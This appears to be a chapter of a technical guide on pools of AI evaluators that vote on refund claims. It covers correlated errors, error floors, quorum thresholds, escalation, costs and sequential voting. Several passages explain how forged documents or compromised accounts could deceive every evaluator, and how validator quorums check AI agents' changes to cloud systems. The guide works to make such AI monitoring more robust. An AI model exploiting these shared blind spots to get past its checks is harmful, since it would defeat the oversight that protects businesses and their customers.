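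Question format also mattered. No question in a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered wrong by every model. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, ten were answered wrong by every model. Chen suggests that when there are only a few options, at least one model in a large pool usually guesses right. Refund votes have only two options, so complete failure may be rare in a large pool, but one lucky guess wouldn't change the majority's verdict.

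### The error floor

Some errors remain however many evaluators vote. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how many under one model of shared difficulty. Each claim has a score U that affects every evaluator, and each evaluator adds its own random noise, ξ. Both follow the standard bell curve. An evaluator errs when

√ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

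falls below a cutoff, which is set to give the right individual error rate e. The latent correlation, ρ, is the weight of the shared difficulty.

In a very large pool, the individual noise cancels out. More than half of the evaluators then err exactly when √ρ × U is below the cutoff, so the pool's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) ÷ √ρ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a bell-curve variable is less than x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In spreadsheets, these functions are NORM.S.DIST and NORM.S.INV. Turkmen and colleagues prove that in this model no other way of combining the votes does better, even with an unlimited number of evaluators.

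Their twelve models had an average latent correlation of 0.55 on medical questions. For evaluators with 10% error, this would give the pool an error floor of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.1)/√0.55) = Φ(−1.28/√0.55) = Φ(−1.73) ≈ 4.2%. On film reviews, the average latent correlation was 0.90, which would raise the floor to 8.8%.

The latent correlation is higher than the error correlation r that Kohli measured, so putting r into the formula gives a floor that is much too low. The next table converts between the two correlations for evaluators with 10% error.

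| Error correlation (r) | Latent correlation (ρ) | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 2.5% |
| 0.39 | 0.68 | 6.0% |

In this model, the shop cannot reach 0.1% with any number of evaluators once r exceeds about 0.07. Even the correlation of 0.08 that Patel and colleagues report between model families would be slightly too high. Better evaluators would lower the floor. With a latent correlation of 0.55, reducing each evaluator's error rate from 10% to 2% lowers it from 4.2% to 0.3%.

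Turkmen and colleagues found that their model closely reproduced how many of the twelve models erred at once. Chen found that the same kind of model underestimated complete failures among 67 models. Both can be right because the discrepancy Chen measured grew with the pool. The formula is useful for seeing how quickly shared difficulty makes a target unreachable, but it isn't reliable enough to set the exact floor.

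A simpler floor requires no assumptions about bell curves. Suppose that on 1% of bad claims, something causes every evaluator to approve. The pool then approves at least 1% of bad claims, whatever its size, even if the shop requires unanimity. More generally, He and Yu prove that if one event makes enough evaluators endorse the same bad claim to meet the threshold, the pool's failure rate is at least the probability of that event.

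The forged receipts in the fault model deceived every evaluator on 3 of 300 bad claims, which implies that adding evaluators cannot reduce the share of bad claims approved below about 1%. At that rate, the shop would pay about 50 bad claims a year instead of the five it allows.

A smaller common cause still uses up part of the allowance. If all the evaluators fail together on 0.05% of bad claims, the shop has only 0.05% left for all other errors. Nine otherwise independent evaluators would exceed that, so the shop would need eleven.

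Showing that a pool will miss its target takes far fewer cases than showing that it will meet it. If every evaluator approves the same two of 300 bad claims, the floor is above 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the shop can stop looking for a larger pool of the same kind. Chen proposes running this small test before building a system that combines models. By the rule of three, showing that the floor is below 0.1% would take 3,000 bad claims with no unanimous approvals.

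Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The shop could ask each evaluator, in separate calls, whether the parcel arrived and whether it failed to arrive. An evaluator that says yes to both must have accepted a false statement, and if two evaluators do so on the same claim, they share an error. In tests on 15 open models, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It cannot detect a shared error when the evaluators accept the false statement and reject the true one.

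### Separate development does not ensure independent failure

Buying evaluators from different companies seems an obvious remedy for shared errors. Software engineers had the same idea decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems usually assumed that the programs would fail independently.

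*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a 1986 journal article by Knight and Leveson, describes their 1984 test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests and was then run on a million more.

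Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independent failures would have produced. Eight programs failed together on two tests. Programs from different universities shared failures, so a common teacher doesn't fully explain them.

Some mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem itself. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several programmers remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Four other programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but this mistake caused joint failures on only eight tests. Two evaluators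 can therefore share a weakness and still rarely fail on the same case.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from a single application and did not mean that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

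Language models have more in common than the students' programs did, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another, at least roughly double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

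Mixing families helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most correlated pairs joined judges from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar result with simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted the same false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly.

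This follows from the formula for two evaluators. When both have high error rates, many of their shared errors occur by chance, and lowering the correlation doesn't remove those. Diversity should matter more to the shop, because its evaluators are more accurate. At 10% error each, the same reduction in correlation would lower the joint error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%, which is still more than three times the 1% that independence would give.

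Adding a weak evaluator for variety can also make a pool less accurate. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On hard questions, a group's majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member. The mixed group beat repeated answers from one model only because its members were similarly accurate.

### Grouping evaluators by shared cause

A designer can reduce shared errors by finding out what the evaluators have in common and changing it. He and Yu's *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* recommends listing possible causes of error, such as a faulty document or a flaw in a model, and recording which evaluators each could affect. If one cause can affect enough evaluators to meet the threshold, that cause alone could get a bad claim approved.

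He and Yu prove that adding evaluators without raising the threshold cannot fix this. If a flaw in one model can already produce five approvals and the threshold is five, those approvals still meet it after a tenth or twentieth evaluator is added. The shop has to change which evaluators can be misled together, or change the rule for counting votes.

The list of causes has to go back far enough to include shared sources. In one of He and Yu's examples, two reviewers query services that look like separate causes but read the same database. Different names can also hide a shared origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. One of them processes images as well as text, but Meta had built it on a model related to the other.

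The shop can vary three things:

- **Models.** Evaluators from different families reduce the risk that a flaw in one model decides a claim. They should be about equally accurate, and the shop should count them as separate only if its tests show fewer joint errors.
- **Evidence.** Some evaluators could work from records that the customer doesn't control, such as the courier's location data or the bank's payment record, so that one forged receipt doesn't reach all of them.
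- **Methods.** A short program can check whether the receipt number exists in the shop's own order database. It can have faults of its own, but a persuasive letter from the customer won't affect it.

The shop can also require approvals from more than one family of evaluators. Suppose five of its nine evaluators belong to family A, two to B and two to C. On 1% of bad claims, a flaw in family A makes all five of its members approve. If any five approvals are enough, those claims pass even if the other four evaluators reject them.

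If the five approvals must come from at least two families, family A can no longer approve a claim alone. At least one of the other four evaluators must also err, which happens 34% of the time if each has an independent 10% error rate. The rule therefore stops about two thirds of the claims that exploit the flaw. The table compares this rule with stricter ones, assuming each evaluator errs 10% of the time overall and errors are otherwise independent.

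| Rule for approval | Bad claims approved per 1,000 | Good claims rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any five approvals | 10.7 | 0.9 |
| Five, from at least two families | 4.1 | 0.95 |
| Five, with at least two from outside family A | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Five, from all three families | 0.9 | 20 |

The two-family rule rejects almost no good claims, but it doesn't bring false approvals down to 1 per 1,000. Requiring all three families does, but it also rejects 20 good claims per 1,000, because the two members of a small family are both wrong fairly often.

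Changing the pool's composition can work better than changing the approval rule. If the pool has three evaluators from each family and requires any five approvals, no family can approve a claim alone. The pool then approves 1.9 bad claims per 1,000 and still rejects 0.9 good ones. If the other two families have flaws of the same size that affect different claims, the pool approves 3.5 bad claims per 1,000.

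None of these rules helps against a receipt that deceives all three families. The shop would also have to group the evaluators by the evidence they see, and require at least one approval from an evaluator that never saw the receipt.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested a quorum rule with this kind of diversity requirement. Validators reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to cloud computing systems. The rule required validators from different model families and in different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. In tests based on 500 scenarios, the system approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single validator. It also weighted votes by past reliability and let some roles veto a change, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the mix of model families alone.

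## Setting the quorum threshold

Most of the nine-member pools so far pay a claim once any five evaluators approve it. Five is the right number when paying a fraudulent claim and rejecting a valid one are equally harmful. A shop that loses far more from paying a fraudulent claim than from angering a customer should require more approvals, and the evaluators' error rates determine how many more.

### The best threshold for independent evaluators

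Let a be each evaluator's false-approval rate and b its false-rejection rate. If k of N evaluators approve a claim, those votes have probability (1 − b)ᵏ × bᴺ⁻ᵏ when the claim is good and aᵏ × (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵏ when it is bad. Dividing one by the other shows how many times likelier the votes are for a good claim than for a bad one. Paying is the cheaper choice when

((1 − b)/a)ᵏ × (b/(1 − a))ᴺ⁻ᵏ ≥ κ,

where κ (kappa) weighs the two mistakes by how often they can occur and what they cost:

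κ = (share of bad claims × cost of a false approval) ÷ (share of good claims × cost of a false rejection).

Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the best threshold, q. It is the smallest whole number that is at least

(ln κ + N × ln((1 − a)/b)) ÷ (ln((1 − b)/a) + ln((1 − a)/b)).

The two logarithms in the denominator are the approval and rejection weights from the discussion of unequal evaluators. If the result is above N, even unanimous approval does not justify paying. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, credit this threshold to work by Sah and Stiglitz and by Nitzan and Paroush.

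In the refund example, (1 − b)/a and (1 − a)/b are both 9, so the left side of the inequality is 9 raised to the power of approvals minus rejections. If half the claims are good and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, κ is 1. A lead of one vote is then enough to approve a claim, so the threshold is five of nine.

If a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, κ is 1,000. A 6–3 vote has a lead of three, and 9³ is 729, which is below κ. A 7–2 vote has a lead of five, and 9⁵ is 59,049, which is above κ, so the threshold is seven. Raising the threshold from a simple majority of five to seven lowers the false approval rate from about 0.09% to 0.0003% and raises the false rejection rate from 0.09% to 5.3%.

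The best threshold also depends on the share of good claims. In the shop's usual mix, 95% of claims are good, which divides κ by 19. The best threshold at a cost ratio of 1,000 is then six instead of seven. If both kinds of error cost the same, it is four, which would lead to about 48 mistakes a year, compared with 89 at a threshold of five. But 42 of those 48 would be approvals of bad claims, and the shop's limit of 1 in 1,000 allows only five. A designer who wants to minimise total cost and also keep each error rate under a limit should therefore compare costs only among the thresholds that meet the limits.

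### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

The next table compares the thresholds for nine evaluators with independent 10% error rates. The last two columns give the loss per 1,000 claims, half of them good, counting each false rejection as one unit.

| Approvals required | Bad claims approved, per million | Good claims rejected | Cost if mistakes cost the same | Cost if a false approval costs 1,000 times as much |
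|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (majority) | 891 | 0.09% | 0.9 | 446 |
| 6 (two thirds) | 64 | 0.8% | 4.2 | 36 |
| 7 | 3 | 5.3% | 26 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 22.5% | 113 | 113 |
| 9 (unanimity) | 0.001 | 61.3% | 306 | 306 |

In the last column, unanimity gives a lower loss than a majority, but about eleven times the loss of a threshold of seven. It minimizes loss only when κ exceeds 9⁷, or about 4.8 million. It also lets one compromised or silent evaluator block every claim.

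The shop doesn't need to know its costs precisely. Seven approvals is the best threshold for any κ between 729 and 59,049, because each additional approval requires κ to be 81 times larger. When costs are uncertain, Li and Hai recommend calculating these ranges and checking whether one threshold covers all the plausible values.

A higher threshold makes the pool approve fewer bad claims but reject more good ones, whereas adding evaluators can reduce both errors. With fifteen evaluators and a threshold of nine, the pool would still approve about 3 bad claims in a million, but it would reject only 0.03% of good ones.

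### Unanimous committees judging database queries

Ullah and Serwadda required their committees to be unanimous because a wrong database query can silently corrupt an analysis, while a correct query that the committee rejects merely goes to a human. They had 15 open models write queries for 82 questions about an online shop's database. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten separately generated databases.

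The six most accurate models served as judges, with their own 492 answers as the test cases. Each judge saw the question, the structure of the database and the proposed query. Ullah and Serwadda tested all 63 possible committees of one to six judges.

Larger committees accepted fewer queries of both kinds, and the one committee of six continued the trend. The improvement was slow at first. The best committees of two or three still accepted somewhat under 60% of wrong queries, while the most lenient single judges accepted more than 60%.

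If three judges each passed 60% of wrong queries independently, only 22% would get past all three. The observed improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the judges often accepted the same wrong queries. These rates are rough because five of the six models answered almost every question correctly, leaving few wrong queries to test.

The study also can't separate the effect of pool size from the effect of the threshold, because under unanimity a sixth judge raises the number of required approvals from five to six. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test other rules, such as four approvals out of six, which might have kept more of the correct queries.

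Results also depended on which model had written the query. OpenAI's gpt-oss:120b was good at telling codellama:34b's correct queries from its wrong ones, but codellama:34b accepted its own correct and wrong queries at about the same rate. A threshold chosen using queries from several sources may therefore be wrong for the source that supplies most of the cases.

### Abstentions and missing votes

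The weight of a missing vote should depend on why it is missing. An outage is equally likely for good and bad claims, so it should have a weight of zero. An abstention may be evidence about the claim. If an evaluator abstains on 2% of good claims and 10% of bad ones, an abstention has a weight of ln(0.02/0.10) = −1.6, close to the −2.2 of a rejection. Refusals by the judge in *UDHRBench* that refused mainly the cases containing violations would also have a negative weight.

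Most systems use a simpler rule. The judge committee in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) drops timeouts and unreadable replies before counting, treats a tie as a no, and gives no score if every judge fails. Li and Hai counted unreadable replies as rejections. They later reviewed 1,149 of these replies with the help of language models and found 149 approvals, one rejection, and no clear verdict in the rest. Counting unreadable replies as rejections protects against false approvals, but it can misstate what the evaluators decided.

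Suppose three of the shop's nine evaluators use a provider that goes down. The shop could keep its threshold of five or require a majority of the six votes it receives.

| Rule with six votes | Bad claims approved | Good claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Five approvals | 0.006% | 11.4% |
| Four approvals | 0.13% | 1.6% |

Neither rule meets both of the shop's limits, so the shop should call substitutes or hold the claim until the provider recovers. Lowering the threshold automatically is also dangerous, because an attacker who could silence six evaluators would leave the decision to a majority of the other three, which approves 2.8% of bad claims. Requiring a minimum number of votes prevents this.

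When too few evaluators agree, the system should record "no decision" rather than a rejection. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that returns "abort" with the reason. In its example, ten agents vote, up to two may be compromised, and a verdict needs five votes. If the agents agree on a verdict but give different reasons for it, the protocol can accept a verdict that leads by a single vote. The paper shows that a firm guarantee would require a lead larger than the number of compromised agents.

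Kota proposes letting evaluators abstain because a forced yes or no can hide missing evidence. In one example, three models had to answer whether the S&P 500 index would rise above 6,699.99 before January 2026. The index had passed that level, but all three answered no because their ten sources were forecasts from 2023 and 2024 and they found no report of the crossing. With abstention allowed, two abstentions and one yes would send the question to a human. Kota hasn't tested whether models would abstain on the right questions.

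### Two thresholds with escalation between them

The shop can approve claims with many votes, reject those with few, and escalate the rest for review. The right cut-offs depend on the cost of a review. Suppose half the claims are good, a false rejection costs 1 unit, a false approval costs 1,000, and a review costs 0.2 and is always correct.

| Approvals out of nine | Chance that the claim is bad | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of refusing | Cheapest action |
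|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.002% | 0.02 | 1.0 | Pay |
| 6 | 0.14% | 1.4 | 1.0 | Escalate |
| 5 | 10% | 100 | 0.9 | Escalate |
| 4 | 90% | 900 | 0.1 | Refuse |

With these two thresholds, the pool itself approves only 3 in every million bad claims and rejects only 0.09% of good ones, but it escalates 5.2% of good claims and 0.09% of bad ones. Of the shop's 100,000 yearly claims, about 4,950 would go to review, and all but about four of those would be good. Seeing so few bad claims could make the reviewers careless about catching them.

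Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, tested this kind of withholding on arithmetic. They asked 50 copies of Llama 3 70B the same question and gave no answer if too few copies agreed. Raising the threshold increased the share of delivered answers that were right from 61% to 88% on multiplication and from 48% to 65% on longer expressions. The increase came from withholding a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, not from producing more right answers.

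Each threshold needs its own test data. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) let a model act alone on its acceptances or rejections only if calibration put the upper limit on the error rate for that type of decision below 5%. BioMistral-7B issued only four rejections in calibration. Even if all four had been right, the upper limit would have been 82.2%, so the system escalated all of its rejections. MMed-Llama-3.1-70B issued enough rejections, but too many were wrong, and its lowest upper limit was 8.4%.

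Two thresholds can also determine when to stop asking for votes. *ConSol* (2025) uses a test that Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each vote, the test calculates how many times likelier the votes so far are under one answer than under the other. Voting stops when this ratio rises above (1 − β)/α or falls below β/(1 − α), where α and β are the allowed rates of the two possible errors.

For the shop's limits of 1 in 1,000, the two cut-offs are 999 and about 0.001. Each vote multiplies or divides the ratio by 9, so the shop would stop when either side led by four votes, since 9³ is only 729 and 9⁴ is 6,561. Each kind of mistake would then occur in about 0.15 cases per 1,000. The procedure also needs a maximum length. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) typically stops after six or eight rounds and marks the result as capped, and the shop could escalate such claims.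 This calculation again assumes that votes are independent, and copies of one model could quickly build a lead of four for the wrong answer.

### When evaluators err together more on one kind of claim

Evaluators may share more errors on bad claims than on good ones, because someone may have designed a bad claim to deceive them. Errors on good claims tend to have other causes, such as an unclear photograph that only some evaluators misread.

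All three of Kota's models also rejected true statements when no source explicitly confirmed them. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a panel of model judges rejected 7.5% of correct programs when the vote was lopsided and 33.7% when it was close. Its approval rate for incorrect programs rose less, from 39.1% to 53.6%. The paper attributes part of the difference to strict judges outnumbering lenient ones on the panel.

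To see how this moves the threshold, suppose 2% of bad claims come with a misleading document that gives each evaluator a 70% chance of approving the claim. Each evaluator still approves 10% of bad claims overall, and errors are otherwise independent. Half the claims are good, and a false approval does 50 times as much harm as a false rejection.

The formula for independent evaluators gives a threshold of six, with a predicted loss of about 6 units per 1,000 claims. With the misleading document, the loss at that threshold would be about 370 units, and the best threshold would be eight, with a loss of about 211. If the shared errors affected good claims instead, and a false rejection were 50 times as bad as a false approval, the best threshold would fall from four to two.

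The best threshold changes because the document usually misleads some evaluators but not all. A document that always misled all nine would add the same expected loss at every threshold, so the best threshold would barely change.

Strong correlation on bad claims can make unanimous approval weaker evidence than a vote of eight to one. Suppose a shared flaw makes all nine evaluators approve the same 1% of bad claims, and their other errors are independent. Nine approvals are then about 39 times as likely for a good claim as for a bad one. Exactly eight approvals are about 10 million times as likely, because the one rejection rules out the shared flaw.

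Li and Hai found the same reversal in their model, which extends the shared-difficulty model behind the error floor by allowing different correlations for good and bad cases. In 38 of the 162 combinations of settings they checked, more approvals were not always stronger evidence. The correlations for good and bad cases differed in all 38. A shop could hardly justify rejecting claims because every evaluator approved them, but it could check more unanimously approved claims against independent evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly checks high-risk approvals against source documents.

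Li and Hai then measured how much the choice of threshold matters with real models. They asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers: factual claims with evidence, worked mathematics problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes. They used half the items to estimate error rates and correlations, and the other half to test the thresholds.

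The loss is the percentage of good items rejected plus κ times the percentage of bad items approved. The committees had three to nine members, and κ ranged from 0.25 to 4. Ignoring the votes and either approving or rejecting every item, whichever gives the lower loss at each κ, would give an average loss of 75.

| Threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Chosen for costs, assuming independence | 52.50 |
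| Chosen for costs, with measured correlations | 50.77 |

Accounting for costs therefore produced about 82% of the improvement over majority voting, even when independence was falsely assumed. Including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33). For committees of copies of one model, choosing the threshold reduced the loss by only about 2% compared with majority voting, because the copies usually voted together and most thresholds gave the same result.

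The average latent correlation between open models from different families was almost the same on good items (0.58) as on bad ones (0.60), though the gap was much larger for some pairs, especially on factual claims and misconceptions. The experiment compared thresholds that used correlations with thresholds that ignored them, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.73 points came from treating good and bad items separately. The correlation estimates were also rough, and about three quarters of the committees' correlation tables needed mathematical correction before the model could use them.

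In practice, the shop can first choose a threshold from the costs and then check it on the calibration set. Counting the approvals each claim received gives the cost of every threshold without a model of correlation, but the shop needs enough bad claims with high approval counts to judge the strictest thresholds.

### Raising the requirement with the stakes

The formula also gives different thresholds for small and large refunds. Suppose wrongly refusing an honest customer costs the shop $40, wrongly paying costs the amount of the refund, and 95% of claims are good. If the shop sets no fixed limits on error rates, a pool of nine independent evaluators should require four approvals for refunds up to about $84, five up to about $6,800, and six above that. If larger claims are more often fraudulent, the threshold should rise at smaller refund amounts.

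In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu apply this principle to changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. They give each change a consequence score from 0 to 1. The score starts from the largest of three risks: how much of the system the change affects multiplied by the access it needs, how hard it is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. An irreversible deletion therefore scores high even if the data isn't sensitive. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score further.

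A higher risk score requires more weighted approval and allows less correlation between the validators. In the tests, low-risk changes went to two validators, medium-risk changes to four and high-risk changes to seven. Validators in critical roles could also veto a change if they were confident enough.

He and Yu built 500 scenarios from templates, of which 310 were safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 for calibration and ran the remaining safe and unsafe ones five times each. They also removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time.

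| Configuration | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model, same threshold schedule | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| With generic instead of specialist roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

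Diversity and specialist roles mattered most. Vetoes reduced unsafe approvals by 3.4 percentage points and increased rejections of safe changes by only half a point. Because a veto requires unanimity only among a few chosen members, it avoids many of the rejections of safe changes that requiring everyone's approval would cause.

The effect of raising the threshold with the stakes remains unknown, because He and Yu used the same schedule in every version of the quorum and never tested a fixed threshold. The closest test is the quorum made of copies of one model, which had the same thresholds and committee sizes as the full system yet approved slightly more unsafe changes than the single evaluator. This suggests that the schedule achieves little when validators share their errors. However, the comparison is confounded because the copies were of a compact model, while the single evaluator was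 the agent that had proposed the change.

The 0.3% figure is also less certain than it looks. It comes from 2 approvals in 600 trials, but those trials covered only 120 unsafe scenarios. By the rule of three, even zero approvals across 120 independent scenarios would give an upper limit of about 2.5% on the true approval rate.

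## Comparing the cost of another evaluator with its benefit

The shop's pool has nine evaluators because no smaller pool keeps the chance of each mistake under 1 in 1,000. A designer who has no fixed limit, or who wonders whether a limit is worth its cost, can instead keep adding evaluators as long as the expected loss they prevent is greater than what they cost.

### What each extra pair is worth

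With majority voting, only odd sizes are useful, so evaluators join two at a time. If a pair lowers the pool's error rate by Δ, each call costs c, and a wrong decision costs L on average, the pair saves Δ × L per claim and costs 2c. It pays for itself when L is greater than 2c ÷ Δ. If the two kinds of mistake have different rates or costs, the saving is

The average benefit per claim of adding another evaluator is (share of bad claims × fall in false-approval rate × cost of a false approval) + (share of good claims × fall in false-rejection rate × cost of a false rejection).

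The next table assumes that a call costs $0.05 and that each evaluator errs independently on 10% of claims. Each step up in pool size adds two calls to each of the shop's 100,000 claims a year, which costs $10,000.

| Step | Pool's error rate | Mistakes prevented per year | Pays if a wrong decision costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% to 2.8% | 7,200 | $1.39 |
| 3 to 5 | 2.8% to 0.86% | 1,944 | $5.14 |
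| 5 to 7 | 0.86% to 0.27% | 583 | $17 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.27% to 0.09% | 184 | $54 |
| 9 to 11 | 0.09% to 0.03% | 60 | $168 |

Each added pair of evaluators removes about two thirds of the remaining mistakes, so a wrong decision must cost about three times as much to justify each pair as it did to justify the previous one. If a wrong decision costs $40, the best pool size is seven. The last two evaluators in the shop's pool cost $10,000 a year and prevent about $7,350 of losses. The shop may still want them, for example because the $40 leaves out damage to its reputation, but keeping them to meet its error limit has a net cost of about $2,650 a year.

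The price of a call varies widely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collected 5,003 short verdicts from each of several models, at about 0.04 cents per verdict for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.4 cents for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), having Claude Opus 4.6 look for errors in long mathematical solutions cost about 40 cents per case. At half a cent per call, every amount in the last column would be a tenth as large, and going from seven to nine evaluators would be worth the cost above $5.44.

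### The same step with shared errors

Suppose instead that 4% of claims mislead every evaluator, and that errors on the rest are independent, with each evaluator still wrong on 10% of claims overall. The error correlation is then 0.375, close to what *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured. Going from seven evaluators to nine lowers the pool's error rate only from 4.04% to 4.01%. The shop would prevent 35 mistakes a year instead of 184, so the two extra evaluators would pay for themselves only if a wrong decision cost more than $289. The pool would still make about 4,000 mistakes a year on the claims that mislead every evaluator, however many evaluators it had.

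The benefit can also be negative. The earlier example of copies of one model assumed an error rate of 82% on a tenth of claims and 2% on the others. Seven copies are wrong on 9.77% of claims and nine copies on 9.88%, because a larger pool more often reaches a wrong majority on the difficult claims. Going from seven copies to nine would cost the shop $10,000 a year and add about 106 mistakes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the same effect in repeated answers from a single model.

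Accuracy also peaked at a moderate jury size in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which varied the number of model judges on two tasks. Juries of seven or eight were best at judging whether summaries were complete, and juries of five and eight were best at judging whether answers were grounded in their sources. Accuracy fell slightly beyond those sizes.

A calibration set of 600 claims is too small to directly measure the benefit of adding evaluators to a pool that already has several. If errors are independent, going from seven evaluators to nine would correct about one claim in the set. But the set can show whether the pool's existing mistakes are mostly wrong answers that won by a narrow majority, which two more votes might reverse, or claims that nearly every evaluator got wrong.

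### Delay, labels, maintenance and attacks

The price per call leaves out several other drawbacks, including delay, which depends on the slowest vote the pool has to wait for. Suppose the shop sends out nine calls at once, and each takes 5 seconds nine times out of ten and 30 seconds otherwise. If the pool requires unanimity, it has to wait for every evaluator, so 61% of claims take 30 seconds. If it needs only five matching votes, it can usually finish without the slow calls, and only about 1.6% of claims take that long.

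A new evaluator also has to take the calibration test. The calls cost only $30 for 600 claims that the shop has already labelled. Labelling the claims costs much more because it takes about 130 hours of expert time, by the earlier estimate. The shop also needs new labels whenever the mix of claims changes.

The test has to be repeated because models change. *SLMJury* points out that providers update proprietary models without notice, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the same model name may later return different verdicts. A few changed verdicts don't prove an update, though. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent 82 cases to GPT-5.6 Luna twice, it gave the same verdict on 71. The more models a pool uses, the more often somebody has to investigate such differences.

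Each additional account is also another one that an attacker could steal. If an attacker has a 1% chance per year of breaking into any given account, independently of the others, the chance that two or more are compromised in a year is 0.34% with nine accounts and 0.72% with thirteen. The shop enlarged its pool to thirteen to tolerate one compromised evaluator, but this also roughly doubled the chance of having more than one.

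### Asking one evaluator at a time

Most claims don't need all nine votes. Volunteer-computing projects, which run scientific calculations on strangers' home computers, have long avoided the same kind of unnecessary work. *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing* describes the usual method, which is to run each task on two computers and add a third only if their results differ. For evaluators with a 10% error rate, this takes 2.18 calls on average and always gives the same verdict as a majority of three.

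*BOINC* (2019) describes the software behind many of these projects. The software counts how many correct results in a row each computer has returned, and only occasionally checks the work of computers with long streaks. This brings the average number of runs per task close to one. Using the same method for refunds would be risky, because an evaluator with a perfect record on ordinary claims may still accept a new kind of forgery.

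The shop can apply the same idea to its pool of nine by stopping as soon as five votes match, which takes 5.6 calls on average. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives a test for when the remaining votes can no longer change the winner, including when there are more than two possible answers.

A pool can do better still by waiting for a lead instead of a majority. The test that Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced led to a lead of four votes for the shop's limits. Brun, Edwards and colleagues, in *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (2011), developed the same rule for volunteer computing. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and voting stops when one side leads by d, then

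error rate = (1 − p)ᵈ ÷ (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ), and average number of votes ≈ d ÷ (2p − 1).

With the shop's lead of four, this rule has the 0.015% error rate calculated earlier and takes about five calls. A fixed pool would need thirteen evaluators to match that error rate. The table compares this rule with others, including one that stops when the last few answers agree, which *BARS* (2026) lists among current methods for language models.

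| Rule | Average calls | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All nine vote | 9 | 0.089% |
| Stop at five matching votes | 5.6 | 0.089% |
| Stop at four matching votes in a row | 5.2 | 0.047% |
| Stop at a lead of four | 5.0 | 0.015% |
| Stop at a lead of three | 3.7 | 0.14% |

A lead of four beats all the rules above it in both columns. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. The rule would cut the shop's cost of calls from $45,000 a year to about $25,000. A pool of nine would run out of members on about 3% of claims, and the shop would have to settle those another way.

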